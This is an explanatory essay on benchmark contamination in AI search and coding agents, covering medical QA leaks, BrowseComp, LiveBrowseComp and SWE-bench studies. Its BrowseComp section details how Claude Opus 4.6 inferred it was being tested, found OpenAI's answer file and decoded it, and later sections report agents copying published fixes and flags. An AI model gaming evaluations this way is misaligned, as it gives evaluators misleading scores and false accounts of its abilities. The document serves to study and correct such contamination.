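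Han and colleagues avoided the assumption by rerunning the leaked questions with Hugging Face blocked. *Glasseek* (2026), which presents a method for training and testing search agents, likewise reports accuracy on leaked attempts before and after applying defences that filter web pages and restrict access to files.

### Exposure to an answer and dependence on it

An agent is exposed to an answer when it opens a page that contains the answer. It depends on the page only if it would otherwise have got the question wrong. Counting leaked pages measures exposure, but a score is inflated only if the agent depended on those pages.

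Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research only the first 100 MedQA questions because commercial agents are expensive to test. For 60 of them, it opened a page that had both the question and the answer, but its score was only two percentage points higher with search (99%) than without (97%).

Without search, Gemini got only three questions wrong, so it must have answered at least 57 of the 60 correctly. Apart from chance differences between runs, at most three of its 99 correct answers could have depended on a leaked page. Gemini may still have copied some of the others. It doesn't show its full transcript, so Wang and colleagues had to match the questions against the pages it visited and confirm by hand that those pages gave the answer.

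The 97% shows only that Gemini didn't need the web to answer MedQA's questions. It doesn't prove that Gemini can reason about medicine, since it may have memorised some of the questions in training.

Reading transcripts helps to show whether an agent used an answer or only saw it, but it can't fully settle whether the agent needed that answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a language model to grade leaks from 0 to 3. A 1 means that the agent had access to something unintended that may not have been useful, and a 3 means that it demonstrably accessed the answer and passed as a result. This is a clear improvement on counting pages, but a transcript can't show what the agent would have answered without the page. If Gemini opened an answer page and then answered correctly, the attempt could receive a 3 even if Gemini also gets the question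 right without search.

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) sets an upper limit on what retrieval could contribute by subtracting a model's accuracy with no source from its accuracy when given the right source. For Gemini on these 100 questions, the difference could not exceed 3 points. MedQA is now too easy for a model this strong to show much benefit from honest search or much harm from copying.

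Exposure still matters, because a weaker model with the same search tool might need the answer pages that Gemini didn't need. It also varies greatly between agents. Step Deep Research opened answer pages for 9 of the same 100 questions, perhaps because its search engine is geared towards Chinese. It scored 93% with search and 92% without. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed rather than the whole web, opened none.

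### When the leaked page is the original research

Wang and colleagues suspected that Valyu, which had shown no leakage until then, would leak answers on a benchmark made from PubMed. They tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA. Their main text reports a leakage rate of 78%, but their appendix reports leakage on 65 of the 100 questions. They conclude that even a specialised search system is vulnerable when it can search the material a benchmark was made from.

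The conclusion is correct, but "leakage" may be the wrong word for what Valyu did. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) draws on research articles whose titles are questions. The title of one 2011 article is a question about whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. The test taker receives the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe. The abstract reports atrial fibrillation in 16% of the patients on statins and 33% of the others, so the answer is yes.

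A person who saw only the abstract without its conclusion got 78.0% of the test questions right, while one who could also read the conclusion got 90.4%. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues called the version with the conclusion "reasoning-free". An agent that looks up the title will find the complete abstract, which is a shortcut in a test of reasoning from data.

In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) used the same questions but removed the abstracts, to test whether a system could find the relevant research and answer from it. Qiao Jin had also led the work on PubMedQA. GPT-4 scored 39.6% from memory and 70.6% when it received retrieved passages. In one experiment, the retrieval system ranked the source abstract first for 79.6% of the questions. Xiong and colleagues considered this a success, although Wang and colleagues treated much the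 same behaviour as contamination.

Xiong and colleagues have the better case for the version without abstracts. An article from 2011 can't be derived from a benchmark published in 2019. The annotators also marked a question "yes" if that particular article's results supported it, whatever other studies had found, so an agent that read several later trials and reached the opposite conclusion would be marked wrong. The surest way to answer correctly is to find the article, which Wang and colleagues treat as a leak. A doctor with the same question would also want to read it.

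Wang and colleagues' rules don't clearly classify these PubMed abstracts. The rules list the original article behind a question as an example of question-context leakage, which by definition gives no answer, but these abstracts end with one. Under their judge prompt, excerpts from the medical literature count as legitimate unless they contain the exact question paired with its answer. Each of these abstracts has the exact question as its title, but its conclusion may express the answer without using the word "yes".

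An evaluator who wants to test reasoning from the data should provide the shortened abstract and turn search off, because anyone who searches for the title can find the missing conclusion.

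## BrowseComp, a search test whose answer key Claude Opus 4.6 found

BrowseComp is one of the tests that Han and colleagues recommended for search agents in place of older exams. OpenAI released it in April 2025, and AI companies widely report their results on it when they launch a model, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks scores. Its answers are short facts that the agent must find on the open web. If an agent looks up a PubMedQA article, an evaluator can object that it should have reasoned from the data. That objection doesn't apply to BrowseComp, which tests the ability to look things up. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes the same point about tests on the live web in general.

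In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered some BrowseComp questions by finding material about the test itself. In two cases it had decoded OpenAI's encrypted answer file. People then disputed which ways of finding an answer should count.

### Questions written backwards from their answers

According to *LakeQA* (2026), each of OpenAI's question writers started with a known fact and added conditions until only that fact satisfied them all. For example, a writer might start with the name of a minor novelist and ask for an author who was born in a port, taught chemistry before publishing anything and dedicated a second novel to a lighthouse keeper. Many authors were born in ports, and no web page lists those who also fit the other clues, but someone who already has the name can check it in a few minutes.

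The question writers had to confirm that up to five simple web searches did not directly reveal the answer. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), they also confirmed that the models of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent, could not answer the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer made the question harder.

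This produced 1,266 questions that most people can't solve. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers asked people to try BrowseComp questions using only web search, and to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The participants solved 30% of the questions.

Short answers are easy to mark but also easy to leak, since a few words on a web page can give one away. OpenAI therefore published the questions and answers in encrypted form. Both the file and the key are public, because other evaluators need the key to run the test. Search engines index the scrambled text without decrypting it, so the answers stay out of ordinary search results, but a reader who looks for the key can still decrypt them.

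### Nine leaks and two decoded answers

The *System Card* for Opus 4.6 describes two ways Anthropic tested the model. In the single-agent run, one agent searched the web, opened pages and ran code, using up to 10 million tokens per question. In the multi-agent run, a coordinating agent with no search tools divided the work among other agents, which did the searching.

In the multi-agent run, Anthropic found 11 questions that the agents had answered from benchmark material. Nine were ordinary leaks, in which people had published the answers in research papers and online posts, according to Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis*, a commentary on Anthropic's post. For example, a researcher who wants to show how a search agent works may print a sample question with its solution. An agent that searches for the clues about the novelist could then find that page.

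The other two answers came from the answer file. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the agents began with an ordinary search, which in one case used about 30 million tokens and covered dozens of websites in twelve languages. That is about 27 times the average of 1.11 million tokens per question in Opus 4.6's best single-agent run.

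After hundreds of failed searches, the model wrote in its reasoning that the question might come from a test, because it was unusually specific. It also considered that someone might have written a question with no answer to see whether an AI would admit defeat.

The model then worked through a list of known benchmarks. It checked 122 questions from one called GAIA and ruled it out, and later sent other agents to look for BrowseComp. They found the encrypted file and public code for decoding it. The model's web tool couldn't read the file in its original format, so the model found another copy on Hugging Face. It then wrote a short program that decoded all 1,266 answers. In one case it confirmed the decoded answer with a normal web search before submitting it, but in the other it submitted the answer straight away.

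Anthropic calls this the first documented case of a model that started without knowing which benchmark it was taking, then identified the benchmark and solved it in this way. Opus 4.6 may still have known that BrowseComp existed, because Anthropic trained it on web data up to May 2025, a month after OpenAI released the benchmark.

The agents tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed. Login requirements blocked six attempts and unreadable file formats stopped three, according to flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*. On four questions, the agents searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply.

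The agents therefore tried to get the answer file on 18 questions and took an answer from benchmark material on 11, with two questions in both groups. These counts are easy to confuse. The Decoder mentions the 18 attempts and then gives the rate of "such cases" as 0.87% for the multi-agent run and 0.24% for the single-agent run, but 18 out of 1,266 questions is 1.42%. The 0.87% matches the 11 questions answered from benchmark material, and the 0.24% matches three such questions in the single-agent run.

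The higher rate may be due to several agents opening more pages when they search at once, but the comparison is weak. If the true rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. Anthropic also describes the three single-agent cases as additional ones that its earlier detector missed. If that detector had already caught others, the 0.24% rate does not include them.

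Agents can also leave clues for one another, so hints about a test can accumulate online even if no person posts them. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a LessWrong post that discusses Anthropic's findings, explains that some commercial websites automatically create a permanent page for each search a visitor makes. An agent that searches such a site for part of a BrowseComp question may leave its search terms in a public web address. The page might not contain the answer, but it can show a later agent how an earlier one broke up the question or what it had guessed.

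### How Anthropic corrected the scores

Anthropic rechecked the transcripts with an improved detector and, on 6 March 2026, lowered the BrowseComp scores of Opus 4.6 and of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a generally less capable model released in February. In the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers wrong. In the multi-agent runs, it reran the flagged questions with the leaking pages blocked. The table combines the corrections for Opus 4.6 with those in the *System Card* for Sonnet 4.6. The last column converts each score change into a number of questions.

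| Model and run | Score before | Score after | Flagged answers | What Anthropic did | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single-agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Marked them wrong | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | Reran them; 8 were still correct | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single-agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Marked them wrong | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | Reran them; 5 were still correct | 7 |

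Each of the 1,266 questions is worth about 0.079 percentage points, so three are worth 0.24 points. Opus 4.6's correct answers fell from 1,063 to 1,060 in the single-agent run and from 1,099 to 1,096 in the multi-agent run. The two drops are equal only by coincidence. The multi-agent score fell because the agents failed to repeat three of their 11 flagged answers. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, that score would have dropped to 85.94%.

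The multi-agent correction for Sonnet 4.6 is inconsistent by one answer, which is too small a discrepancy to matter in practice. If five of the 11 answers were still correct, the model lost six, which would give a score of 82.15%. The published score of 82.07% corresponds to a loss of seven. Anthropic may have changed one more answer without mentioning it, or may have made a small error.

The reruns test whether the agents needed the leaks. On eight of the 11 questions, Opus 4.6 reached the right answer again after Anthropic removed the leaks it knew about. Sonnet 4.6 did so on only five, so it seems to have depended on leaks more often. But the numbers are small, and the flagged questions may differ between the two models. An agent can also fail a rerun by bad luck on a question it would usually get right.

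Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration of each model. For Sonnet 4.6, this was the run with a limit of 10 million tokens, which scored 74.01% after the correction. The uncorrected runs with limits of 1 million and 3 million tokens scored 64.69% and 69.67%. If those runs also contain copied answers, a larger limit helps slightly more than these scores suggest.

The corrections are all small. A score of about 84% on 1,266 questions has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 2 points, more than eight times the correction for Opus 4.6. But the corrections cover only the leaks that Anthropic's detector caught. Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview that some BrowseComp answers had leaked online "with no easy way to identify them".

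Mythos Preview scored 86.9%, and Anthropic judged the benchmark close to saturation, meaning that better models had little room to score higher. In November 2026, the highest score listed by LLM Reference was 92.1%, which the Chinese company Moonshot had reported for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Whether the model did anything wrong

Anthropic does not consider this a failure of alignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The company had told the model to find the answer and had not limited where it could look. But it said the episode raises concerns about how far a model might go to complete a task, especially a long and difficult one.

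Critics can reply that nobody asked for the answer key. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), goes further and calls the behaviour "a misuse of the system". An AI wrote that assessment, and the OECD notes that the database does not represent its official views. "Misuse" is also an odd word here, since the term normally describes what a person does with a system, and Anthropic was using Opus 4.6 for an ordinary test.

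The criticism is more convincing if it starts from what the model had inferred. The model looked for the old data file because it suspected that the question came from a test. Someone who wanted to know the novelist's name would be happy to get it from that file, but people who set tests already have the answers and want to learn whether the test taker can find them by searching. A person who suspected a test and then opened the answer key could hardly claim to have misunderstood the task.

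In Anthropic's defence, this comparison relies on rules that people learn at school. A student knows without being told that the answer key is off limits, but an agent with a search tool and a difficult question has no equally clear convention to follow. Anthropic itself advises evaluators to grade the result rather than the path. Because there was no rule against looking for the answer key, the model disobeyed no instruction, but that doesn't show it did what the evaluators wanted. By the time it looked for the file, its own reasoning contained grounds to doubt that they wanted this.

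flyingpenguin objects to Anthropic's account for a different reason. Its author argues that "decrypted" makes the episode sound like code-breaking, when the key was in the same public file as the scrambled answers and OpenAI had published the method for using it. On this view, OpenAI had merely obscured the answers. The post criticises Anthropic for leaving out where the key was, and points out that real barriers, such as logins, did stop the agents.

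This is a fair correction. Opus 4.6 did not break the encryption, and using a published key is routine for a model that can program. It is more notable that the model worked out from a single question that it was probably taking a test, and then identified which one. flyingpenguin also finds it interesting that the model got around the file-format problem by finding another copy. The weak encryption makes the episode less like a break-in, but the answer file was still not an ordinary source, because anyone who had to decode it could tell that OpenAI did not want the answers available in plain text.

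Evaluators could make an agent's conduct much easier to judge by telling it not to use copies of the test. An agent that used one anyway would be disobeying a clear instruction. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that such an instruction still can't guarantee a valid score, because the score's validity would depend on whether the system being tested obeyed.

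### Whether the answers should count

The score can be inaccurate even if the model did nothing wrong. Angulo and colleagues hold that access to an answer contaminates a score only when it lets the system succeed "by a route other than the capability claimed". BrowseComp is meant to measure the ability to find an obscure fact from a set of clues. An agent that reads the novelist's name in OpenAI's answer file hasn't used the clues to find the novelist.

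The same file answers every question in the benchmark, so an agent that found it once and kept a copy could score close to 100% without searching again. Finding the file may have been an impressive search, perhaps harder than the one OpenAI had in mind, but the agent's score would be almost no help in predicting how it would do for a user whose question is not in any benchmark.

The case where the model checked the decoded answer on the web is only slightly better. Checking gives a user more reason to trust the answer, but BrowseComp's questions are designed to be hard to solve and easy to check, so an agent that starts from the answer key and then confirms the answer has done only the easy part.

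The nine ordinary leaks show why an evaluator should judge the score separately from the model's conduct. It would be unreasonable to blame an agent for searching for some clues and finding a research paper that happened to print the answer. But that answer measures search skill as poorly as one from the decoded file. Hamin and Edelman's definition of cheating would cover both, because it depends on the damage to the measurement. Anthropic also treated them alike when it corrected the scores. It called its software a "cheating detection pipeline" and the flagged answers "unintended solutions", whether the agent had stumbled on the answer or hunted for the file.

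In the 16 failed attempts, by contrast, the agents did much the same thing as in the two successful cases but gained no points by it. They may have lost points on the four questions where they stopped looking for the answer. An evaluator needs to find the 11 questions answered from benchmark material to correct the score, but should count all 18 attempts to measure how often the model goes after an answer key.

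Other researchers have reached the same conclusion. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a programming task in which Claude Opus 4.8 found the published solution and copied it. The agent broke no explicit rule, but the paper classifies the score as misleading because it measured the ability to find and copy a public answer.

Angulo and colleagues also classify how an agent obtains an answer during a test. The answer may be inside the test environment, on the open web, or behind a barrier that the agent defeats. They reserve the last category for cases such as a July 2026 incident in which models escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked outside systems. Despite the attention to the encryption, the two decoded BrowseComp answers belong in the open-web category with the nine ordinary leaks, because the file, the method and the key were all public.

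Angulo and colleagues argue that the makers of a benchmark can't certify in advance that it is free of such leaks, because the leaks depend on what an agent finds in a particular run. Each evaluator has to check its own transcripts. OpenAI could not have known which pages Anthropic's agents would open almost a year later, and Anthropic's corrections apply only to its own runs.

Blocking pages helps, but it can't catch everything. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic's defence was to filter out search results that contained any variation of the name "BrowseComp". That filter would remove a research paper that names the benchmark and prints one of its answers, but not a shopping site's page that contains only an earlier agent's search terms.

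## Search tests answered from memory

A model can also pass BrowseComp by already knowing the answers, which blocking web pages can't prevent. If it recognises the novelist from the clues, it needs at most one quick search to check the name, but it is scored as if it had found the name by searching.

*LiveBrowseComp*, the May 2026 study in which people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, was mainly meant to measure how much AI agents depend on memory. Its researchers are from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. They use the term "intrinsic knowledge dependence" for when an agent guesses an answer from memory and searches mainly to confirm it. This problem is broader than training contamination, because a model may have learned a minor novelist's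 life story in training even if the BrowseComp question about it was not in the training data.

### What the models answered without searching

Many of the study's scores are pass@4, the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of four attempts. This is a more lenient measure than the average score across attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have a pass@4 of about 34%.

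The researchers gave BrowseComp to six models without any tools, and their pass@4 ranged from 20.4% to 44.5%. MiniMax M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored highest. Its average on a single attempt must be between 11.1%, if it got each solved question right only once in four tries, and 44.5%, if it got each one right all four times.

A comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how an open-book score can hide the difference between knowing and finding:

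| BrowseComp result | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, pass@4 | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| Gain from search | 28.5 points | 49.4 points |
| Open-book, pass@4 | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Open-book, average of four attempts | 60.4% | 61.4% |

The two models have similar open-book scores, but MiniMax's closed-book score is about 60% of its open-book score, while DeepSeek's is less than a third. The open-book scores alone therefore don't show that the models are about equally good at searching.

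The true contrast may be smaller, because the two closed-book runs used different settings. The researchers turned off DeepSeek's "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, but did not control MiniMax's. Reasoning can help on BrowseComp even without the web. Claude Mythos Preview scored 24.0% when Anthropic tested it without tools or thinking mode, but in some of the longer transcripts it worked through the possibilities one by one. Among transcripts of up to 5,000 tokens, 15.1% of the answers were correct, and Anthropic considers this figure a better upper limit on the share the model had memorised. DeepSeek might likewise have scored higher closed-book with thinking on, which would have made its gain from search smaller.

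Smaller models seem to know very few of the answers. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested several small systems on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. Without search, nearly all of them scored close to zero. The paper attributes this to the documents being too recent for current models to know, but the larger models' scores without search make that unlikely. How well these questions test search can therefore depend on the model's size, because a large model can answer some of them from memory.

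### Searching a collection without the answers

The LiveBrowseComp researchers also tested what happens when agents search but can't find any support for the right answer. They used *BrowseComp-Plus*, a collection of about 100,000 documents for 830 questions, with labels showing which documents help with which question. Chen, Ma and colleagues built it so that evaluators could compare agents on the same documents. The LiveBrowseComp researchers removed the documents that supported the correct answers, but left in irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

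| Model | No search, pass@4 | Search with supporting documents removed, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no search. The researchers conclude that agents use search to confirm their own guesses, and drop even correct guesses when they find no support for them.

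The hard negatives alone could have caused some of the fall. If a page describes a different novelist who was also born in a port and taught chemistry, an agent might pick that novelist regardless of how it normally uses search, and so might a person.

The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. If an agent suspected the right answer but withheld it because it found no supporting evidence, it would be following the search prompt correctly but would score zero.

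Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search tool with a program that wrote documents to specification, and counted wrong answers separately from refusals and from attempts that ran out of searches. When every document was irrelevant, the small search agent Search-R1 gave wrong answers 79.2% of the time, up from 19.5% with good documents. OpenAI's small GPT-5 models mostly declined to answer or kept searching until they reached the limit. *LiveBrowseComp* reports only the share of correct answers, so readers can't tell whether an agent that failed was misled or was being careful.

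A fairer test would use the same instruction about guessing in both conditions and include a run with only the irrelevant documents. So far, the experiment shows that a bad search can stop an agent from giving answers it would have given from memory, but not that agents with a normal search tool are mostly confirming what they know. The result could even suggest the opposite, that agents give search results too much weight relative to their own memory.

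### Guessing and then checking

The researchers also used transcripts to trace whether the key information in each search query had first appeared in the agent's own reasoning or in a document it had retrieved. It came from the agent's reasoning in more than half the queries, and in over 60% of those late in the search.

People do research this way too. Someone who reads a lot of fiction might think of five novelists born in ports and look each of them up. This approach is particularly sensible for BrowseComp, whose questions are hard to solve but easy to check. Some developers build agents to work like this. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes a system that lists candidate answers, checks each against every condition in the question, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient.

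*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this working well. The answer to one question was Idaho's state bird, the mountain bluebird. Kimi K2.6 tested American states and capitals, including Austin, Sacramento and Phoenix, against the clues until it reached Idaho. The LiveBrowseComp method would probably count most of those queries as the agent's own ideas, but the agent clearly didn't know the answer when it started. GLM 5.1's mistake was in the checking. It misread a clue, settled on a state in India and made the remaining clues fit.

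More worryingly, agents often seemed to ignore good evidence. When an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Part of this may be harmless, because BrowseComp-Plus averages about six relevant documents per question, and an agent that has learned something from one has little reason to repeat it after finding the next.

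The study by Liu and colleagues, published in August 2026, comes closest to an independent check. They ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with all the documents in place. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document from which the answer could be derived and others did not. Those that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. It is therefore unlikely that agents generally ignore what they find, or that they often answer from memory alone when they can search.

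But it doesn't rule out a large role for memory. An agent that can already guess the answer will search for it by name, find the right document and be counted as having retrieved it. The agents that retrieve nothing useful may be mostly those that lacked a starting point for the search. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate skill at writing queries from prior knowledge of what to search for.

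### Questions about the past 90 days

To remove the advantage of memory, the researchers wrote a test of 335 new questions, also named LiveBrowseComp. Each question has at least one clue that depends on something published in the previous 90 days. The researchers took topics from databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software flaws, and left out widely reported events. The answer itself can be older. One question begins with a software flaw disclosed in 2026, and its answer is the year of a similar flaw, 2020.

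Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The researchers describe the fall as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the scores in their table fell by 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of 28.6.

Two results suggest that memory explains part of the fall. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp, so the new ones don't seem harder to research. Agents also solved a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few steps, as one would expect if they already had likely answers from memory, and that cluster largely disappeared on the new test.

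Memory is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If it did, MiniMax M2.5 should have lost the most, because it had by far the highest closed-book score of the six models in the table above. It lost 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1, whose closed-book score was about half as high, lost 34.1. New questions also have no leaked answers online, so agents lose any help they were getting from search-time contamination.

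The BrowseComp scores used for comparison may also be a problem. The LiveBrowseComp study describes running all the models with the same software. But its scores for DeepSeek v3.2, 51.4% on BrowseComp and 65.0% on the Chinese-language version, are identical to those that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, took from developers' reports. If the study also took its scores from developers' reports, part of the fall could come from differences between the developers' software and the study's.

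The conclusion that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict rankings on new questions is also too strong. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new questions was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the models came in the same order on both. Between the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, it was 0.87. The order changes somewhat, but models that do well on BrowseComp still tend to do well on the new questions.

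EvoBrowseComp, a similar test from the Chinese technology company Tencent, had broadly similar results in June 2026. Its answers depend on facts that became available in 2026. On the 400 English questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without them. Three other models scored between 22.8 and 28.4 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved 24% of the English questions, so this test may be slightly harder.

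An agent's search budget can also affect these scores as much as its ability does. Wang, Wang and colleagues allowed 40 tool calls per question. At its maximum reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded this limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%.

Questions about recent events also have to be replaced regularly. Developers will train newer models on text from 2026, and LiveBrowseComp's questions will have the same weakness as BrowseComp's. Wang, Wang and colleagues plan to update their test yearly. *LiveNewsBench* generates its questions automatically from recent news articles, so they should be easier to replace.

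### Subtracting the closed-book score

Subtracting a model's closed-book score from its open-book score can hide how many new answers it finds by searching. Questions the model gets right either way cancel out, so the difference is the percentage it gets right only with search minus the percentage it gets right only without search. A model that finds many new answers but replaces many correct answers it remembered with wrong ones could therefore show no gain.

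Subtraction also penalises a model that can answer many questions from memory. Suppose two agents can each find 60% of the answers they can't give from memory, and never lose a correct answer by searching. An agent that answers 10% of the questions from memory gains 60% of the other 90%, or 54 points. An agent that answers 40% from memory gains 60% of the other 60%, or only 36 points, although it searches equally well.

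One way to correct for this is to divide the gain by the share of questions the model got wrong without search. MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5 points out of a possible 55.5, or 51%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 out of 79.6, or 62%. DeepSeek still leads, but the gap shrinks from about 21 points to 11. The correction is imperfect, because the questions a model can't answer from memory are probably also harder to search for.

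Neither calculation corrects for prior knowledge that helps a model search. A model that can't name the novelist may still have learned in training which ports had chemistry schools, and so write better queries. Because its closed-book answer would be wrong, both calculations would count the whole gain from searching as search skill.

Experiments with invented facts suggest that familiarity with the material helps models. *SynthWorlds* (2025) compares models on matching sets of documents about the real world and an invented one, and finds that they do better on the real one even when they can retrieve the relevant pages. In *MemoReason* (2026), models answered questions about a document they had been given, and their scores fell when the researchers replaced real names and facts with fictitious ones. Yet on questions that required reasoning, only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers matched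 the original, real-world answer. Familiar material was easier for the models to work with even though they were mostly not reciting memorised answers, and a closed-book test can't measure that advantage.

Evaluators who want to compare search methods can instead use a model that has memorized fewer of the answers. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) used one model to write the final answers from what different search agents found. Without any documents, DeepSeek got 36.65% of the 3,869 test questions exactly right, while the smaller Qwen3-32B got 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B so that better results would be more likely to reflect better searching. This doesn't help someone testing a particular product, because the product comes with its own model and whatever that model has memorized.

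## Old hacking contests and software bugs whose solutions are published

LiveBrowseComp's questions are about recent events, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Cybench and SWE-bench Verified instead reuse problems that people solved in public, sometimes years ago.

Cybench has 40 challenges from past "capture-the-flag" contests, in which people investigate a deliberately flawed program or a puzzle until they find a secret string, called the flag, that proves they solved it. Contestants and organisers often publish write-ups that explain the solution and sometimes include the flag. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bugs in open-source software. The agent receives the code from before the bug was fixed and has to fix it. The real fix is in every later version of the software and may also be in the stored record of changes to the code.

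An agent that takes the test today can look up solutions that didn't exist when people first faced these problems. The fixes and many of the write-ups are older than the benchmark, so blocking pages published after the benchmark would not remove them. Nor would it remove the question bank behind the Medbullets questions.

### What CAISI found in its own transcripts

In December 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported the results of a search of its old transcripts for unintended solutions. It searched with language models, and people then checked every successful case. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a published solution three times and the older o3 once. CAISI found no successful cases among the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

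On SWE-bench Verified, o3 read a later version of the code in two of 498 tasks. Counting both as failures would lower its score by only 0.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 looked at some later changes in the code's history, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on.

CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model in its Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but no guess was right. CAISI also discovered that agents had found one Cybench flag without using the web, in a settings file that someone had accidentally left within their reach.

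The agents had internet access on SWE-benchVerified because they needed to install software packages, but other evaluators were running it offline. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the benchmark's documentation had no clear preferred setting, so the centre learned about the offline runs only from transcripts those evaluators had posted.

### Copied fixes in 2026

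Copying was far more common in a 2026 study of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Jain, at the coding-tool company Cursor, used a language model to review one attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 at each task (*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and less often from the code's history.

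Jain then removed the history and blocked the internet, except for installing packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This 14-point drop is large, but much smaller than the amount of copying would suggest, because copied fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1). Opus 4.8 could apparently produce a working fix for about three-quarters of the bugs whose fixes it had copied, so it often used an answer it didn't need, as Gemini did with its medical answer pages.

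The 14-point drop may overstate the model's dependence on copying, because blocking the internet also cut off ordinary documentation. But some of the fixes it produced offline may have come from memory. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some of that benchmark's tasks.

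Copying also changed which model scored higher. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own model Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% with open access and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. After Jain closed off the history and the web, Composer's score fell to 71.6%, while Opus 4.6's barely changed, at 76.1%.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it prefers benchmarks based on private code and has one of its own. But its own model, Composer, had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro. Agents copied more when Jain told them to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later changes from the code history they supply.

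Some evaluators already block these sources. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says the research group runs that benchmark without network access and deletes all code history after the bug report. The Center for AI Safety found agents looking for existing fixes in its early runs. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center hid the code history and blocked GitHub, where the fixed code is public, but warns that stronger models may find other ways to get the fixes.

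### Rules that ban write-ups and allow reference works

After searching its transcripts, CAISI also rewrote its instructions. It had never told agents not to look up flags or walkthroughs for Cybench tasks, so GPT-5 broke no stated rule by doing so.

CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. CAISI's original instruction to use only the materials provided was too strict, because it ruled out downloading the software's source code, even though human researchers often do that. The new rule allows agents to download and inspect the source code but not to look up detailed analyses of the flaw or ready-made exploit code.

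CAISI's coding tests are now fully offline, but its security tests allow agents to install packages and visit a list of approved websites. CAISI allowed this because it had seen agents make legitimate use of the web in these tests. They had read software documentation and "cheat sheets" for programming languages, and had used FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their known factors, during cryptography challenges.

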